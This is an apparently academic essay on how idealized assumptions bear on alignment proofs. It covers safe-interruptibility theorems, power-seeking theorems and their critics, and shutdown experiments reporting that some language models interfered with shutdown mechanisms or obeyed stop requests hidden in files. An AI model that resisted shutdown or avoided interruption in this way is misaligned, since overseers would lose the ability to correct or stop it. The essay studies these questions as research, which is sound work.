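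To see the rules at work, let the core C be that an agent maximizes expected reward and faces a 1% chance of shutdown. A theorist adds three assumptions: the task is worth exactly 10 (A1), tampering with the switch always works (A2), and tampering is free (A3). R is the result that the agent tampers. Suppose the theorist has not yet worked out which assumptions matter and derives R three times:

| Derivation of R | C | A1: worth exactly 10 | A2: always works | A3: free |
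|---|---|---|---|---|
| From C, A1, A2 and A3 | rises | rises | rises | rises |
| Tampering works 90% of the time | rises | rises | zero | rises |
| Also, the task is worth 1,000 | rises | zero | zero | rises |

A1 gains credit from the second derivation but loses it in the third, so a rise in p(R|X) is only provisional. A3 rightly keeps its credit, because the agent would not tamper if the downside were large enough.

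However, all three derivations also assume that the agent knows the task's value. The theorist did not list this assumption in the table, and the rules apply only to assumptions that somebody has identified. When the human knew the task's value but the agent was unsure of it, the agent left the switch alone. The theorist could follow both rules correctly and become more confident in C without discovering that C depends on the agent knowing the task's value.

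Another reason to treat the rising values for C with caution is that deriving R without A2 shows that A2 is unnecessary, but not that C is necessary. To show that C is necessary, someone has to remove it. Climate scientists do this in "control runs", which remove the warming effect of added carbon dioxide from a model. The model then typically fails to reproduce the observed warming of about 1°C. Lehtinen counts such failures as evidence for the link between carbon dioxide and warming.

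Lehtinen also criticizes Schupbach's proof for assuming that a modeller who accepts the favoured explanation is nearly certain that the next derivation will succeed. Somebody who expects success can't learn much from it, so he thinks the proof covers only trivial cases. Whether he is right depends on the favoured explanation. Suppose the explanation is that R does not depend on A1, and the modeller thinks this 50% likely. A derivation without A1 is certain to succeed if the explanation is true and certain to fail if it is false. The modeller therefore thinks success is only 50% likely, and will learn a great deal from it. The criticism is stronger if the explanation is only that the core matters, because A1 might matter as well.

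### Evidence for one result can support another

Lehtinen concedes to Orzack and Sober that deriving R in more ways does not change how well R fits the observations, so it adds no direct empirical support. But he thinks the extra derivations can connect R to evidence for something else.

His main example is a family of climate models that estimate both past and future warming. Thermometers can confirm only the past warming. If both results keep appearing as modellers change the details of clouds and ice, both probably depend on the models' shared core, which includes the effect of carbon dioxide. Measurements of past warming then support that core, which in turn supports the forecast.

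Thermometer records of past warming support the forecast only if both the warming and the forecast are robust results. If modellers had derived the forecast just once, it might depend on a false assumption about clouds that plays no part in explaining past warming, and the records would then not be evidence for it. Past warming would also stop being a reason to trust the core or the forecast if somebody later derived it without the core.

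Lehtinen claims only that this kind of support is incremental, and he grants that it may never be very strong. McLoone has objected that it may not exist, because a core combined with a false assumption has a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. Lehtinen answers that modellers can have good reason to think a false assumption is irrelevant before they derive the result without it. Scientists treat most idealizations this way, but the support then depends on expert judgement where a proof is missing.

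Dethier, in *The Unity of Robustness*, goes further than Lehtinen and argues that agreement among models confirms a hypothesis in the same way as agreement among experiments. Lehtinen disagrees, partly because he thinks repeating an experiment can be informative while repeating a derivation adds nothing. This assumes that the derivation was right the first time. A second person or a computer checking a long proof can find a mistake, although this is evidence about the proof and not about the world.

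### Systems that do not exist yet

Climate scientists can check their models against the temperature record, but there is no record of how AI systems far more capable than today's behave. Any evidence for a forecast about such systems therefore has to come from existing ones and support the forecast through the core structure that the models share.

A theory might assume that AI systems maximize expected reward, and derive from this both that some current models resist shutdown and that their more capable successors will resist it more effectively. Experimenters have observed the first result, but it supports the forecast about successors only if the models resisted because they were maximizing reward. The shutdown experiments so far leave that open. The models may instead have misunderstood their task, in which case their resistance would be little evidence about reward maximizers.

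An experimenter could test whether a model resists shutdown because it is weighing expected rewards or because it has misunderstood the task. If it is weighing rewards, it should resist less when it has less to lose, when shutdown is less likely, and when the penalty for tampering is larger. If it has misunderstood the task, its behavior should change when the task is explained but not when the stakes change. Researchers could repeat the test on successive generations of models to see whether the reward-weighing pattern grows stronger or fades. Extrapolating that trend would still be risky, but it would be based on measurements.

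More theorems from the same core assumptions cannot replace such evidence. If several power-seeking theorems all describe optimal agents, their agreement does not show that future systems will be close to optimal.

A robust theorem can be useful even if its core is unsupported. The Hardy–Weinberg law, for example, describes how gene frequencies behave without natural selection, random drift and other disturbances. It is strictly false of every natural population, but biologists use it as a baseline for studying the effects of those disturbances. Alignment researchers could use a theorem about optimal agents as a similar baseline for studying real systems. The theorem could also serve as a warning to developers, who, unlike most ecologists, have some control over whether the core comes true. If every system with a certain structure resists shutdown, developers can try not to build that structure,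 though they would need tests to tell whether training had produced it anyway.

The theorem is worth much less as a forecast. Suppose that R has a 60% probability if the core is true of some future system, and that new derivations raise this to 90%. If the core is false, R has a 10% probability either way. If the core is 80% likely to be true, the derivations raise the overall probability of R from 50% to 74%. If the core is only 5% likely to be true, they raise it from 12.5% to 14%. Learning that the core is true would raise it from 12.5% to 60% without any new derivations.

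## Which false assumptions in an alignment proof are harmless?

A proof about an idealized agent can easily contain ten false assumptions, and few people have time to test them all. It helps to know why the theorist made each one. Michael Weisberg's *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) distinguishes three practices, each with its own justification.

*Galilean idealization* means simplifying a problem to make it solvable now, with the intention of correcting the simplification later. Galileo wanted to study falling bodies without air resistance, but he had no vacuum, so he used the least resistant medium available and assumed the difference was small. Such a simplification is justified only until better mathematics or faster computers can handle the fuller model.

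*Minimalist idealization* keeps only the causes that make a difference. Physicists can derive Boyle's law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume, by assuming that gas molecules never collide. They do collide, but at low pressure the collisions don't change the prediction. As long as that is true, physicists don't need to add them back to the model.

*Multiple-models idealization* uses several incompatible models because no single model serves every purpose. The US National Weather Service, for example, forecasts with three models that contradict one another because this makes its predictions more accurate. The justification is that a modeller usually has to trade some of one virtue, such as generality, for more of another, such as precision.

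Walmsley, in *Everything Wrong with Multi-Model Idealization*, objects that this last category misdescribes how climate scientists use groups of models and isn't a kind of idealization. For checking a proof, he seems right, since having several models doesn't make a false assumption in any of them harmless. He also finds Weisberg's notion of minimalist idealization too minimal.

Rohwer and Rice (2013), in *Hypothetical Pattern Idealization and Explanatory Models*, argue that some models fit none of the three categories. Their example is the Hawk–Dove game, which biologists devised to explain why animals of the same species rarely fight to the death. Suppose two animals compete for a resource worth 2 points of fitness, and an injury takes away 10. Hawks fight until one of them is hurt, doves retreat from hawks, and two doves share. Two hawks average (2 − 10)/2 = −4 each, so hawks do better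 than doves only while hawks are rare. The population settles at one hawk in five, where both types average 0.8.

The game assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually, and no later version is meant to correct this. It is meant only to test whether selection acting on individuals *could* produce restraint, which many biologists had thought required selection between groups. It is not meant to isolate the real causes of restraint in any species.

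Some alignment proofs are best read as counterexamples. If someone claims that every sufficiently intelligent agent must resist shutdown, a proof that one ideal agent would not resist refutes the claim, however unrealistic that agent is. The false assumptions become a problem when someone uses the proof to predict how real systems will behave.

### How much does a theorist have to put back?

The usual defence of a Galilean idealization is to remove it, which philosophers call de-idealization. Some of them take this to mean returning to a complete description of the real system. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, reply that no science has a complete description of anything, so this standard is itself an idealization. They require only that the model be close enough, for the purpose at hand, to something more realistic, which may contain idealizations of its own. They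 describe three ways in which physicists show this:

- **Varying a parameter.** The ideal gas law ignores the size of molecules and the attraction between them. The van der Waals equation adds a constant for each, and turns back into the ideal law as both constants go to zero. This shows when the ideal law is safe to use, namely at low pressure and high temperature.
- **Changing the kind of model.** The earliest models of black holes assumed perfect symmetry, and for a long time physicists suspected that the singularities inside them came from that assumption. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking later derived singularities without it, using different mathematics and a somewhat different definition of a singularity.
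- **Measuring.** Physicists refine a model repeatedly and check whether its predictions move closer to measurements made in different settings. The size of the remaining gap shows how far they can trust the model at each stage.

Luo and Chua's standard is sensible for alignment, where a complete description of a future AI system is impossible. It is also easy to abuse, because whether a model is "close enough" depends on its purpose. A stick figure is close enough to a person for studying how arms and legs swing, but not for studying facial expressions. A theorist therefore has to state the model's purpose before claiming that the model is close enough.

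### One sentence, several claims

Assumptions can also be classified by their role in the model. In *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010) distinguish three types, which are the substantive and tractability assumptions of their later work and a third type they call Galilean. A Galilean assumption sets a real disturbance to zero to isolate the mechanism, as when an economist ignores foreign trade. (Weisberg uses the word differently, for idealizations that make the mathematics manageable.) They worry most about results that depend on tractability assumptions, which often have no evidence in their favour.

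Economics has a good example of the damage a false assumption can do. Robert Solow's 1957 method for measuring productivity growth assumes perfect competition for convenience. Under perfect competition, the price of a product equals the cost of making one more unit, so economists can use the price, which they can observe, in place of the cost, which they can't. As Hindriks (2005) recounts in *Unobservability, tractability and the battle of assumptions*, economists later derived a second version of the measure that should have agreed with the first but didn't. When Werner Roeger dropped the assumption of perfect competition, he found that firms' market power explained more than 90% of the difference, so the discrepancy came mostly from Solow's assumption.

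The philosopher Alan Musgrave took a different approach in 1981. He was answering the economist Milton Friedman, who had argued that false assumptions do not matter if a theory predicts well. Musgrave pointed out that one false-looking sentence can stand for several different claims, some of which may be true. Applied to "the agent is optimal", his three types are:

- **Negligibility assumption:** real agents fall short of optimal, but not by enough to change the conclusion.
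- **Domain assumption:** the theorem applies only to agents that are optimal, or nearly so.
- **Heuristic assumption:** optimality is a first step, and a later model will drop it.

Mäki, in *The truth of false idealizations in modeling*, distinguishes defenses of an assumption that are partly about the world from those that are about theorists' plans and methods. Claims about negligibility and domain are of the first kind, so if they are true they help to justify the assumption. The claim that a later model will drop the assumption is about theorists' plans, and the claim that the assumption makes the problem tractable is about their mathematics. Both can be true while the conclusion remains unsupported. When an alignment paper says "we assume optimality for simplicity", this explains why the assumption is there but gives no reason to think it harmless.

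Mäki also thinks Weisberg was wrong to tie tractability to later correction. A theorist may leave something out for convenience and then discover that it makes no difference, so there is nothing to correct.

The role of the optimality assumption varies from paper to paper. In theorems about power-seeking, it is part of the mechanism, because the agent seeks power in order to get the most reward. Research that infers people's goals from their behaviour first assumed optimal humans largely for convenience, and later models allowed for mistakes. Hindriks found the same variation in economics, where Robert Hall and Roeger both assumed that firms charge a constant mark-up over cost. Hall's method of estimation needed the assumption, so a critic would have to find another method. Roeger could have managed without it but thought the evidence for large fluctuations in the mark-up was weak, so a critic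 would need better data.

### Six models and their defences

The table sorts six models from alignment theory by kind of idealization. Several could fit in a different category, because the kind of idealization depends on what someone uses the model for.

| Model | False assumption | Kind of idealization | Defence it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking theorems | The agent's policy is optimal | Minimalist | Evidence that falling short of optimal does not change the conclusion |
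| Utility indifference, which compensates an agent so that it is neutral about shutdown | The compensation is exactly right | Galilean | A limit on what the agent does when the compensation is slightly wrong |
| Deference in the off-switch game | The robot reasons perfectly about what the human wants | Minimalist | The same result for a robot that reasons badly |
| Goodhart theorems, in which pursuing a proxy reward defeats its purpose | The agent can adopt any policy | Galilean | A version limited to policies that training can produce |
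| Inferring rewards from human behaviour | People make mistakes according to a known rule | Multiple-models | Similar inferred rewards under different rules |
| Agents with unlimited computation | Thinking takes no time or memory | Hypothetical pattern | None for a proof of possibility; a bounded version for a forecast |

### Safely interruptible agents

The proof about interruptions in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) shows how this sorting works in practice. The paper begins with a robot that learns by trial and error. It earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and if the robot is outside, a human has to switch it off and bring it in, so it earns nothing. Going outside is therefore worth at most 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors. The human wanted to keep it dry without changing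 its job. In a worse case, the robot might learn to disable the switch.

An agent is safely interruptible, roughly, if it learns to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky (2017) classifies safe interruptibility as one part of corrigibility, an AI system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown by its overseers. Orseau and Armstrong model an interruption as temporarily replacing the agent's policy with a different one. Whether this affects what the agent learns depends on the learning algorithm.

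Their example is a small environment with two states, home and away. At home, the agent can stay for a reward of 0.9 or leave for a reward of 1. While away, it can earn 1 again, but an interruption forces it to take an action that earns 0. Each reward counts half as much as the one a step earlier. Without interruptions, earning 1 at every step is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, while staying at home forever is worth 1.8.

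The standard algorithms Q-learning and Sarsa both estimate the value of each action. After each step, they move the estimate towards the reward received plus half the estimated value of a next action. Q-learning uses the best next action, even if the agent takes a different one, so leaving home scores 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 with or without an interruption. Sarsa uses the next action the agent actually takes. An interruption forces an action that earns nothing immediately and at best 2 from the next step on, so it is worth only 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. This lowers the score for leaving home to 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. If interruptions occur half the time, leaving home scores 1.75 on average. Staying at home scores 1.8, so the Sarsa agent stays there, where nobody interrupts it.

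Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. They also repaired Sarsa with a small change, which makes it learn from an action its own policy would have chosen instead of the forced one. The theorem for Q-learning rests on these assumptions, among others:

| Assumption | Role | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning ignores the forced action | Substantive | The result fails, as it does for Sarsa |
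| There are finitely many states, and the agent can get from any of them to any other | Domain | A weaker result holds for a different agent |
| The reward function is correct | Domain | The agent learns the wrong task, interrupted or not |
| Interruptions depend only on the current state | Tractability | Most of the results still hold |
| Learning slows down towards zero | Tractability | The estimates may never settle |
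| The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often | Negligibility, if the agent is real | The estimates may stay wrong |

Designers can make the substantive assumption true by choosing the right algorithm, which isn't possible for most assumptions in economics or biology. The assumption that learning slows down is more problematic than it looks, because Orseau and Armstrong say the real difficulty arises when an agent keeps learning in a changing environment, and an agent whose learning has almost stopped cannot keep up with change.

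Assuming that an agent can get from any state to any other rules out permanent mistakes. Orseau and Armstrong drop this assumption in a second theorem, about an agent that can learn any deterministic computable environment. No computer could run this agent, and its shortfall from optimal behaviour vanishes only on average over time. The theorem also uses a lenient standard, comparing the agent with an optimal agent that has the same history. A robot that has driven off a cliff meets this standard if it does as well as possible at the bottom. Orseau and Armstrong offer the theorem as a counterexample to the idea that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown. It shows that such an agent need not resist, but it doesn't guarantee that a real robot will avoid cliffs.

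### After finitely many steps

The Q-learning theorem describes behavior in the limit, and real agents stop long before that. Its proof also assumes that interruptions occasionally fail, because an agent that is always overridden in some state never learns what its own choices there would lead to. Under one schedule that satisfies the theorem, the agent explores at random with probability 1/√n on its nth visit to a state, and an interruption succeeds with probability 1 − c/√n, where designers can choose any c with 0 < c ≤ 1.

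With c = 1, the off switch does nothing on the first visit, works 90% of the time on the 100th, and 99% of the time on the 10,000th. Another schedule in the paper depends on the total number of steps instead, and with the same constant it takes about 10^43 steps to reach 99%.

Setting c = 0.01 makes the switch 99% reliable from the start, but the agent then explores much less. Suppose a human presses the switch on every visit to a state with two actions, and the agent already prefers the forced one. It tries the other action with probability c/(2n) on the nth visit. Over 10,000 visits, the expected number of tries is about five if c = 1, but 0.05 if c = 0.01. To expect even one try with c = 0.01, the agent would need more than 10^86 visits. The theorem still applies because the expected number of tries grows without limit, but no robot will operate long enough to benefit.

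Too little exploration can bring back the behaviour that the theorem rules out. Suppose a Q-learning agent in the two-state environment starts with every estimate at zero and never gets to try the good action when it is away from home. It will value leaving home at 1.45 at most, against 1.8 for staying, so it avoids the place where people interrupt it. It does this because it hasn't learned what the good action is worth, not because the interruptions count against leaving, but an operator would see the same behaviour. Starting every estimate at 2 solves the problem in this example, because the untried action then looks attractive. A finite-time guarantee would therefore have to account for the starting estimates, even though they make no difference in the limit.

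Part of the result holds at every step, in that no Q-learning update lowers the estimated value of a choice because a human then forced a bad action. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether the same is possible for policy-search algorithms, which adjust the policy directly. Developers commonly train language models with such algorithms, and the theorem does not cover models trained this way.

### Replace, rederive, compare

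The practical test of an assumption is to replace it and derive the conclusion again. Replacing Q-learning with Sarsa showed that the conclusion depends on how forced actions are treated.

The right replacement for a false assumption depends on what people know about the real system. Fuller (2025), in *Tractability assumptions and derivational robustness, a matchmade in heaven?*, uses work by the philosopher James Woodward to distinguish two cases. If a quantity has one known, stable value, the modeller should use it, and it doesn't matter that the result fails for other values. Newton's law of gravity would mispredict the planets' orbits if the gravitational constant were different, but this is no objection to the law. If several values are equally realistic, as with how much people in economic models care about fairness, a result that holds for only some of them is suspect. Fuller concludes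 that tractability assumptions do not all need the same test. Designers of interruptible agents know the learning algorithm, so they should analyse that one, but they don't know how often operators will press the switch, so they should check the result across a range of frequencies.

Sometimes nobody can do the mathematics without the assumption. In their second theorem, Orseau and Armstrong keep the agent's policy fixed between bursts of exploration to simplify a proof. They say they expect the theorem to hold without this assumption, but they do not prove it. A theorist can then try to reach the conclusion with different mathematics, as Penrose and Hawking did. It may also be possible to simulate the model, for example by training agents with realistic amounts of exploration and counting how often they avoid interruption. Luo and Chua warn that a single successful prediction usually provides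 little support, so the experiment should be repeated as the agents become more realistic.

If neither approach is feasible, the theorist can turn the assumption into a domain assumption and claim the result only for agents that satisfy it. The proof stays the same, but anyone who wants to apply it has to show that their agent satisfies the assumption. For Q-learning with c = 0.01, that would mean showing that the agent had tried the actions people kept overriding.

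## Do power-seeking theorems hold for agents that are not optimal?

In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a few intermediate goals would help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Philosophers call this the instrumental convergence thesis. For example, staying switched on and having plenty of resources would help both an agent that wants to cure a disease and one that wants to make paperclips. Researchers have tried to prove versions of the thesis with power-seeking theorems, and the best known of these assumes that the agent's policy is optimal.

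*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proves the claim in its title for Markov decision processes with certain symmetries. Suppose an agent has to choose between two actions that lead to separate parts of its environment. If every future available after the second action has a counterpart among those available after the first, most reward functions make the first action optimal. A related theorem covers agents that maximize their long-run average reward. They tend to avoid any state they can never leave when there are others they could settle in, and models often represent shutdown as a single state of this kind.

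"Most" has a technical meaning here. For any assignment of rewards to states, shuffling those rewards among the states in every possible way gives at least as many versions that favour the first action as favour the second.

For example, suppose an agent can shut down at once, or continue and then pick one of three other outcomes, and its reward depends only on the outcome. There are 24 ways to assign rewards of 10, 5, 3 and 0 to the four outcomes. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of them, so an optimal agent avoids shutdown in the other 18. If the four rewards are instead independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the best, and an optimal agent avoids shutdown with probability 3/4.

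Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a state as, roughly, the reward it could get from then on by acting optimally, averaged over possible reward functions. If the rewards in the example are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, shutting down gives a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and continuing gives 3/4, the average of the best of three. Continuing is power-seeking in this sense, though it does not involve taking anything from anyone. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others.

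### Where the noise goes

The researchers who proved the power-seeking theorems expected their main conclusions to extend to agents that fall short of optimal, but whether they do depends on how the agent falls short. One common model of imperfect choice is the softmax rule. The agent picks each option with probability proportional to e^(v/T), where v is the option's value and T is the noise level. When T is near zero, the agent almost always picks the best option. As T grows, its choices approach uniformly random.

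Suppose the agent applies this rule to the four outcomes, as if it were picking a destination. No outcome has an advantage before the rewards are drawn, so at every noise level the agent ends up in each with probability 1/4 and avoids shutdown 75% of the time.

Now suppose it applies the rule to the two actions in front of it, where continuing is worth the best of the three rewards it could then choose. With uniform rewards, the probability of avoiding shutdown is 3/4 − 3∫₀¹ x(1 − x)/(1 + e^(x/T)) dx, which falls towards 1/2 as T grows:

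| Noise level T | Soft choice among four outcomes | Soft choice between two actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (optimal) | 75% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 75% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 61% |
| 1 | 75% | 56% |
| 10 | 75% | 51% |

A planner that compares whole plans and sometimes misjudges them is more like the agent in the middle column, while a system that decides one step at a time and sometimes makes mistakes is more like the one in the right column. Some training methods give an agent a bonus for keeping its choices random. This can turn the second kind of agent into the first, because actions that lead to more possible outcomes then become more valuable. The assumption that an agent is nearly optimal is therefore too vague to determine how often it avoids shutdown.

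*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops optimality and assumes only that the agent is "retargetable". The agent's decision rule takes a setting, such as a reward function, as input. Suppose that each setting that makes the agent favour shutdown can be rearranged into n others that make it favour something else, and that no two of the original settings lead to the same rearranged one. Then at least n times as many settings favour the alternatives as favour shutdown.

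They illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, where the player can die at once or survive to reach a cherry or an apple. An agent is retargetable away from death if it maximizes utility, picks an outcome at random, or takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1. An agent that always chooses death is not retargetable in this way.

The theorem covers far more agents than the original one, but it depends only on which action is more likely under each reward assignment, not on how much more likely it is. The softmax agent that chooses between two actions is retargetable at every noise level, because it is more likely to continue than to shut down under three quarters of the reward assignments. At T = 10 it still shuts down 49% of the time, so the theorem holds for this agent but is almost useless for predicting what it does.

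### Goals that training leaves open

Developers do not shuffle rewards at random, and a trained agent may not pursue the reward it was trained on. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) therefore considers only goals that fit the agent's behaviour in training. It gives the example of CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. An agent whose goal is the coin and one whose goal is the end of the level behave identically in training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

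Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks a goal at random from all the goals that fit the training. The agent then enters a situation where it can choose to shut down and from which it cannot return to any familiar state. If it can reach n other states where it could collect rewards repeatedly, and it cares enough about future rewards, then at least n/(n + 1) of the possible goals make it avoid shutdown. With three such states, this is again 3/4.

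Their model also treats shutdown differently. In the model of Turner and colleagues, an agent that has shut down goes on receiving the reward for that state forever, but here it receives the reward only once. This makes the result depend on another of their assumptions, that no reward is negative. Suppose a permanent reward is worth ten times a single one, and there are three other states that the agent can reach at once and stay in:

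- If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, an optimal agent shuts down in only one case in 4,000.
- If they are uniform between −1 and 0, it avoids shutdown only 14% of the time, because it prefers one loss to an endless series of them.

If the shutdown reward also lasts forever, the figure is 75% in both cases. A lasting reward suits an agent that cares about the state of the world after it is shut down, while a one-time reward suits an agent that cares only about what happens while it is running. To choose between them, a theorist would have to know which kind of goal training produces.

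The random choice of goal is harder to defend. It treats a shutdown in a new situation as unrelated to every shutdown the agent has experienced. A robot that obeyed its off switch 10,000 times in training would be just as likely to resist in a new building as a robot that had never seen a switch. Real networks generalize from similar cases, though experiments with CoinRun show that they may not generalize as their developers hope.

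### Power without rewards

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) drops the assumption that agents add up rewards over time. His agents move through a finite tree of choices and chance events and care only about the final outcome. He draws their utilities at random, assuming that shuffling a set of utilities among outcomes doesn't change its probability, that no pattern of utilities is ruled out in advance, and that agents are not indifferent between all outcomes. He still assumes that agents maximize expected utility, which he acknowledges is a substantive assumption.

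Tarsney measures power by the set of lotteries an agent can choose from, where a lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. If one path offers every lottery that another does, plus some more, a random agent is more likely than not to take it. If the path extends the agent's influence in every direction, the agent is practically certain to take it and will accept some risk to do so. But if the larger set contains only a relabelled copy of the smaller one, as in the theorem of Turner and colleagues, Tarsney can guarantee only that the agent is at least as likely to choose the larger set.

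He also proved that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what random agents prefer. For example, an agent might choose between two paths that lead to the same four possible outcomes. The first path lets it eliminate one outcome and makes the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2 and leaves 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that gives one outcome a utility of 0 and the rest 1 expects a utility of 1 from the first path and 5/6 from the second. An agent that gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the rest 0 expects 1/3 from the first path and 1/2 from the second. Which path gives more power therefore depends on how many of the outcomes the agent likes.

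Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may have limited predictive use, because most real choices open some possibilities and close others. He makes an exception for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Such power would let an agent bring about almost any outcome, so it is attractive whatever the agent wants, unless the agent already expects to do very well without it or would lose a lot by trying to get it. Predicting whether future AI systems will seek power therefore depends on whether they will have such a chance, or will face rivals strong enough to make them lose a lot by trying.

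### What the results have in common

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also studied agents with random desires, and found that they converge on few goals. Thorstad (2024) lists these in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* as keeping options open, preserving one's current aims, and leaving less to chance. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes in its summary of Gallow's argument that these are biases towards certain choices, not guarantees. They also need not favour taking power from people. Gallow points out that disempowering humanity could close off options, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

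Most of the positive results share three assumptions, and optimality is not one of them. They assume that the agent's choice depends on a goal or some other setting, that any shuffled version of that goal counts equally, and that more outcomes can be reached by continuing than by shutting down. Tarsney does not need the shuffling assumption when one path offers everything another does. To apply this to survival, he has to assume that an agent that survives could, by doing nothing, produce the same results as if it had died.

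Relaxing the symmetry assumption weakens the result much more than adding noise, which never brought the probability of avoiding shutdown below 50%. Suppose developers have a 90% chance of giving an optimal agent a goal that makes it accept shutdown, and that its goal is otherwise random. In the example with four outcomes, the agent avoids shutdown with probability 0.1 × 0.75 = 7.5%. Adding a million more outcomes that it can reach only by continuing would raise this to only about 10%.

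Turner and colleagues knew that their counting gave every permutation equal weight, and that developers try to specify good rewards. They argued that it may still be hard to find a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. This may be true, but it is a claim about developers' abilities, and the theorems do not support it. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) went further and predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. Even if this is correct, it does not show how likely developers are to produce one of those objectives.

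### Ngo and Turner on optimal policies

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, told Turner in an online discussion that it was a mistake to think about optimal policies at all. He suggested that an optimal human would be born knowing enormous amounts of information, which doesn't help predict what actual humans do. He also argued that in any environment like the real world, an optimal policy would be impossibly complex and take infinite computation to find. He thought such a policy differed in kind from intelligence, as a cheat sheet differs from skill, even if both give the same answers in simple cases.

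Turner compared his work to a physicist's spherical cow, a simplified model that can be given more detail later where it matters. He also argued that, to avoid shutdown, an agent only has to notice some plan that is better than shutting down, even if it isn't the best plan, and that a reasonably intelligent agent could do this for most goals.

Ngo answered that some abstractions make people understand a subject less well, so Turner needed to show that his did not. He added that the goals agents learn may look nothing like a random sample of reward functions. For example, neural networks might readily learn to follow rules but rarely learn to plan towards outcomes. Agents could then do well under almost any training reward without acquiring a drive for power.

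Turner later wrote that Ngo had been right about optimal policies, and that ignoring him had been a serious error that made Turner's own work much less useful. He still thinks the theorems reveal something interesting about the utility functions an agent might use internally when it plans, but not about optimal policies for a reward function.

Turner may concede too much about optimality, since his work with Tadepalli shows that some of the conclusions hold without it. Ngo's point about learned goals is a more serious objection, because it applies to the symmetry that the later theorems still require. Restating the theorems in terms of internal utilities instead of rewards does not avoid this objection, because training shapes those utilities too.

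### Thorstad's objections

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes three claims that arguments about AI risk often conflate. The weakest is that power would help many agents achieve their goals. A stronger claim is that many agents will pursue power, and a much stronger one is that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad observes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

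He argues that the theorem of Turner and colleagues is about avoiding shutdown, which is much weaker than the strongest claim, since an agent could avoid shutdown to save the whales. This is correct, but a defender of the theorem does not need it to show that a catastrophe would follow. An agent that resists shutdown is harder to correct if its goal turns out to be harmful, and Tarsney points out that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough reason to worry. Estimating that probability would still require evidence about real training.

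Thorstad also asks what would happen if developers replaced the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. In the example with shutdown and three other outcomes, an optimal agent with independent random rewards avoids shutdown with probability 75%. If nine Dreamland states replace shutdown, the agent stays out of Dreamland with probability 3/12, or 25%.

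A defender could say that a sophisticated agent would see all nine states as versions of the same thing. Thorstad finds this plausible but thinks it undermines the counting argument, since the same reasoning could apply to the outcomes that follow from continuing. The best reply is to count only differences that matter to the agent's goal. There may well be more of these differences among the outcomes of staying on than among the ways of being switched off. But counting them requires knowing something about the goal, which the theorems were supposed to make unnecessary.

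Thorstad further objects that shuffling an agent's values reveals little about what it will do. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he places on these two acts would make him a robber, but this doesn't mean he could easily have become one. Listing more crimes he could commit doesn't make it more likely. Krakovna and Kramar partly answer this objection by shuffling only the values that training has left open, but Thorstad expects broad training to leave few dangerous possibilities open. As evidence, he reports that the language model GPT-4o refused when he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research.

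A model's answer in a chat is weak evidence of what it does when somebody interrupts its work. His earlier paper makes the better point that the theorems treat agents as clever enough to defeat humanity, but model them too simply to capture how they might understand or weigh the reasons against doing so. An agent could understand those reasons and still not act on them, so whether it would act on them also has to be tested by experiment.

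### Do shutdown experiments test the theorems?

The experiment described earlier, in which a shutdown interrupted models solving maths problems, included more than 100,000 trials. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, report that some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. The 2025 preprint, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, reports that the rate depended on how clearly and forcefully the prompt gave the instruction and on how strongly the prompt evoked self-preservation. Thorstad notes that the results for most of the models are evidence against widespread resistance.

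*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu et al., 2026) tested seven models in more varied settings. The researchers took recordings of AI agents working on programming and command-line tasks, and of real sessions between developers and coding agents. They cut each recording at some point, inserted a request to stop, and observed whether the model stopped, postponed, refused, or first checked a digital signature to see whether the request was genuine. They used 50 recordings from each of three datasets, six kinds of request and ten cutting points, for a total of 63,000 tests across the seven models.

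The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on the programming tasks, 1.4% on the developer sessions and 3.6% on the command-line tasks. The worst result was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on the command-line tasks, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%. Without the signature check, the rate on the command-line tasks rose to 47.5% for Qwen and from 0% to 23% for Fable 5. Much of the apparent resistance may therefore come from uncertainty about who is asking. In 32 further tests per model, the researchers hid an unauthorized stop request in a file or query result. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of them, and Qwen obeyed none.

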